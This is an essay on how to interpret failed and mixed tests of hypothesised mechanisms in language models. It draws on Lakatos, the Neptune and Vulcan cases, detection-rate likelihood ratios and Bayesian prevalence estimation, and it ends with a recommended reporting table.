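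The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. Uranus didn't follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation for an irregularity in Mercury's orbit and named the supposed planet Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained the irregularity. Astronomers couldn't have known from the failed predictions alone that an unknown planet was the right explanation for Uranus but not for Mercury.

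A failed test on a language model can also have several explanations. The researchers may have looked in the wrong layer. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that the heads that help settle the meaning of ambiguous words, like the previous-token heads that Trott studied, are in different layers in different versions of Pythia-14M. A test designed around one version could easily miss those heads in another. An intervention can also fail because other parts of the model compensate for the removed component. And if the model can't do the task at all, as with the two-hop questions on which most of Allen-Zhu's models scored near chance, the test provides little evidence about how a more capable model would do it.

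#### How a detection rate limits the excuse

Researchers can measure how often a tool misses. Suppose they try it on 20 built networks that are known to contain the mechanism, and it finds the mechanism in 18. In networks without the mechanism, it reports a false positive 10% of the time. If the tool then finds nothing in a language model, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1-\text{detection rate}}{1-\text{false-positive rate}}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx0.11$$

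Someone who gave the mechanism a 50% probability should now give it 10%. They can still attribute the result to an error in the tool, but they have to accept that such an error would occur only one time in ten.

| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of a miss | Probability after a miss, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 44% |

Twenty controls give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. After 18 successes, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, in which case the mechanism would still have a 24% probability of existing after a miss. Repeating the test on more models helps if the misses are independent. With a detection rate of 60%, three misses reduce the probability of a mechanism that all the models should share from 50% to 8%. But if the tool systematically misses the mechanism in large models, three misses are only slightly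 stronger evidence than one.

It is reasonable to blame the instrument for a failed search when its detection rate is close to zero. If the Earth moves around the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that nobody observed this shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, because it was too small for earlier instruments to detect. The failure to see it before then was therefore weak evidence against Copernicus.

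The controls also need to resemble the real case. Korznikov and colleagues showed that a sparse autoencoder can do much better on an easy control than on a realistic one. Models trained on text with a planted variable, like Jerpelea's, would be more realistic controls for Levinson's search than a small transformer trained on symbols. Jerpelea suggests planting several variables in the same text, which would provide several controls per model. But planting a variable in the text doesn't guarantee that the model represents it, and the ring was not the dominant pattern in the activations of Jerpelea's model. If Levinson's method missed the variable, the method might be at fault, or the model might not represent the variable in the form he was looking for.

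### Revising a theory after a failure

Researchers who still believe in a theory after a failed test usually revise it. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1970) proposed a way to tell useful revisions from excuses. He argued that we should judge a series of theories, in which each new version keeps the central idea but changes some of the assumptions around it. The series is progressive if each version predicts something new and unexpected and some of those predictions turn out to be true, and degenerating if not.

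Proposing Neptune was a progressive revision, since it predicted where astronomers would find a new planet, and they found one there. Proposing Vulcan was also reasonable, because it made a prediction that could be checked, but that prediction was false.

Ravfogel's team attributed the overlapping phases in Pythia-6.9B to a steady supply of new facts. By itself, that explanation accounts for the failed prediction without making a new one. Researchers could test it on facts that appear only early in training, which they could identify in a model with public training data. The model should finish memorising those facts well before a probe can separate true statements about them from false ones. If memorisation and separation still develop together, the revised explanation has failed too.

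By contrast, one could reply that cancellation takes place in Pythia but is spread over so many layers that no measurement would show it. This protects the theory by removing a prediction, which Lakatos calls a "content-decreasing" reinterpretation. The theory of in-context learning could also lose predictions if "something like gradient descent" came to include any method that improves with more examples.

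Narrowing a claim after a mixed result can be reasonable if the narrower claim makes new predictions. For example, the clusters that passed Levinson's test were slightly larger on average, so someone could propose that belief states occur mainly in larger clusters. The size difference may well be due to chance, but the proposal can be tested by checking whether larger clusters also pass more often in a different layer or model. Saying only that belief states occur in some clusters and not others makes no new prediction.

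#### Two limits of Lakatos's standard

Lakatos doesn't regard every successful prediction as progress. If we know that one swan is white, he writes, the claim that all swans are white is no advance, because it can lead only to more facts of the same kind. This is sensible advice for a theory of how a mechanism works, since finding one more model with the same attention pattern adds little to an explanation of what the pattern does. But a general claim about language models is about how many of them have the mechanism, so a tenth model that passes the same test is the kind of evidence it needs.

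Lakatos also held that a failed prediction doesn't refute a theory until a better theory is available. According to the encyclopedia's article on him, he probably didn't think scientists should always keep a failing theory until then. Either way, waiting for a better theory would be too lenient here, because researchers can have good evidence that Pythia doesn't compute truth by cancellation without knowing how it does. They need a rival theory to explain the model's behaviour, but they can reject a claim about one mechanism without one.

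### One success, one failure or a rate

People who read the same mixed result can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what a single success or failure is worth.

One approach is to count any success as showing that the mechanism also exists in the naturally trained model. This makes most sense when a tool often misses mechanisms but rarely reports one that isn't there. Suppose it finds a mechanism 30% of the time when the mechanism is present and reports it 1% of the time when it is absent. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 30 and a miss has one of 0.71. It would take about ten independent misses in the same model to cancel one success, so requiring every test to succeed would discard good evidence.

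This reasoning fails if the false-positive rate is high or unknown. At a rate of 10%, 13 independent tests have a 75% chance of producing at least one pass when there is nothing to find. Even a true positive shows only that one model has the mechanism.

The opposite attitude is to count any failure as a refutation. Supporters of a theory can always blame a failure on some assumption, and a strict rule prevents them from keeping the theory whatever the results. It also encourages researchers to make precise claims, because a vague one is hard to refute. Shen and colleagues refuted the universal claim about gradient descent quickly because it was so definite.

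Rejecting a universal claim after a single miss ignores errors in the test. If every model has a mechanism and the tool detects it 95% of the time, 13 independent tests have a 49% chance of producing at least one miss, which would lead researchers to reject a true claim. They also wouldn't learn whether the mechanism is rare or almost universal, which is often what people want to know.

#### Estimating how common a mechanism is

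The third attitude treats generality as a rate to estimate across models. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, developed a method for this in psychology and neuroscience. Researchers test each person separately, then estimate what share of the population has the effect. If that share is *γ*, the test's false-positive rate is *α* and its detection rate is *β*, the probability that a randomly chosen person passes is

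$$\theta=(1-\gamma)\alpha+\gamma\beta$$

If *k* of *n* people pass, replacing *θ* with *k*/*n* gives the estimate

$$\hat\gamma=\frac{k/n-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}$$

Ince and colleagues usually set the detection rate, *β*, to 1, because the real rate depends on how strong the effect is in each person. This makes the estimate cautious, since it counts everyone the test missed as lacking the effect.

If 5 of 13 clusters pass a test that detects every real case and has a false-positive rate of 0.1, an estimated 32% of the clusters have the mechanism. With a false-positive rate of 0.3, the estimate falls to 12%. If the false-positive rate is 0.1 but the test detects only 60% of real cases, the estimate is 57%. The same count could therefore mean that the mechanism is rare or that most of the clusters have it, depending on the test's two error rates, which can't be worked out from the count.

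This method also shows how much evidence a claim about "most" requires. If the test has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and never misses the mechanism, at least 11 of 13 must pass before researchers can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that half or fewer have it. Weaker claims need less evidence. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, calculate that with a false-positive rate of 5%, either four passes in five or 22 in 50 would put the lower end of a 96% interval at about a quarter of the population.

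Estimating how many members of a population show an effect can reveal effects that cancel out in the average. In one of the 2021 paper's simulations, the population's average effect was zero because some people responded in one direction and others in the opposite direction. Yet 32 of the 50 simulated people showed a clear effect, and the paper's method estimated that 62% of the population would. A mechanism's effects could cancel out in the same way when averaged over many language models. The method can also estimate what share of a population has an effect above any given size, which helps when the effect is present in most models but small.

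The 2022 paper lists deep neural networks among the things researchers could study with this method, though they would have to solve some problems first. The method can't estimate a rate across models from just one, so Levinson's 13 clusters only provide a rate for clusters in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The method also assumes that the models are independent draws from the population. Models from one family share data and architecture, so nine seeds of the same Pythia model may provide little more evidence about language models in general than one model would.

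A rate can also hide an important pattern. Suppose every model above a billion parameters had a mechanism and every smaller one lacked it. In a sample split evenly between the two groups, a rate of 50% would be correct but wouldn't show that the result varied with size. Despite these problems, a rate is the best way to express a general claim, because unlike the other two attitudes it uses both the passes and the failures.

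### What to report

Readers with any of these attitudes can use the same report if it gives the counts behind each conclusion. The table shows how such a report would present Levinson's result.

| What to report | Levinson's result | What it helps readers judge |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and its population | Belief states in clusters at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B | Whether one success or failure could settle the claim |
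| Every case tested, with its result | 5 of 13 clusters passed at least one version of the test | Whether the mechanism exists, and how common it is |
| Null controls | 0 of 3 passed | Whether a success could be a false positive |
| Positive controls | The search found 5 of 5 hidden sources in a small transformer | Whether a failure could be a miss |
| Size of the effect, with a comparison | In the interior of cluster 512_504, the mixture weights explained 44% of the variance and the best latent 31% | How much the mechanism contributes |
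| What the cases have in common | The same layer, autoencoder and text, and possibly some of the same latents | How many independent observations there are |
| Remaining explanations, and a test of each | Correlated surface features, which a comparison with the best pair of latents could test | Whether a revised theory makes new predictions |

Counts are more useful than percentages because 5 passes in 13 and 38 in 100 are both about 38%, but the larger sample gives much stronger evidence. The positive controls should cover both the search and the final test, since a method can find the right clusters and then wrongly reject them.

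*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar list and adds that if several mechanisms fit the evidence equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of choosing one. It concedes that researchers can still choose a question that favours their preferred explanation, but says they should state this so readers can treat it as an assumption. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. An exploratory study can reasonably leave some rows of the table empty, as long as nobody later cites it as a test of the general claim.
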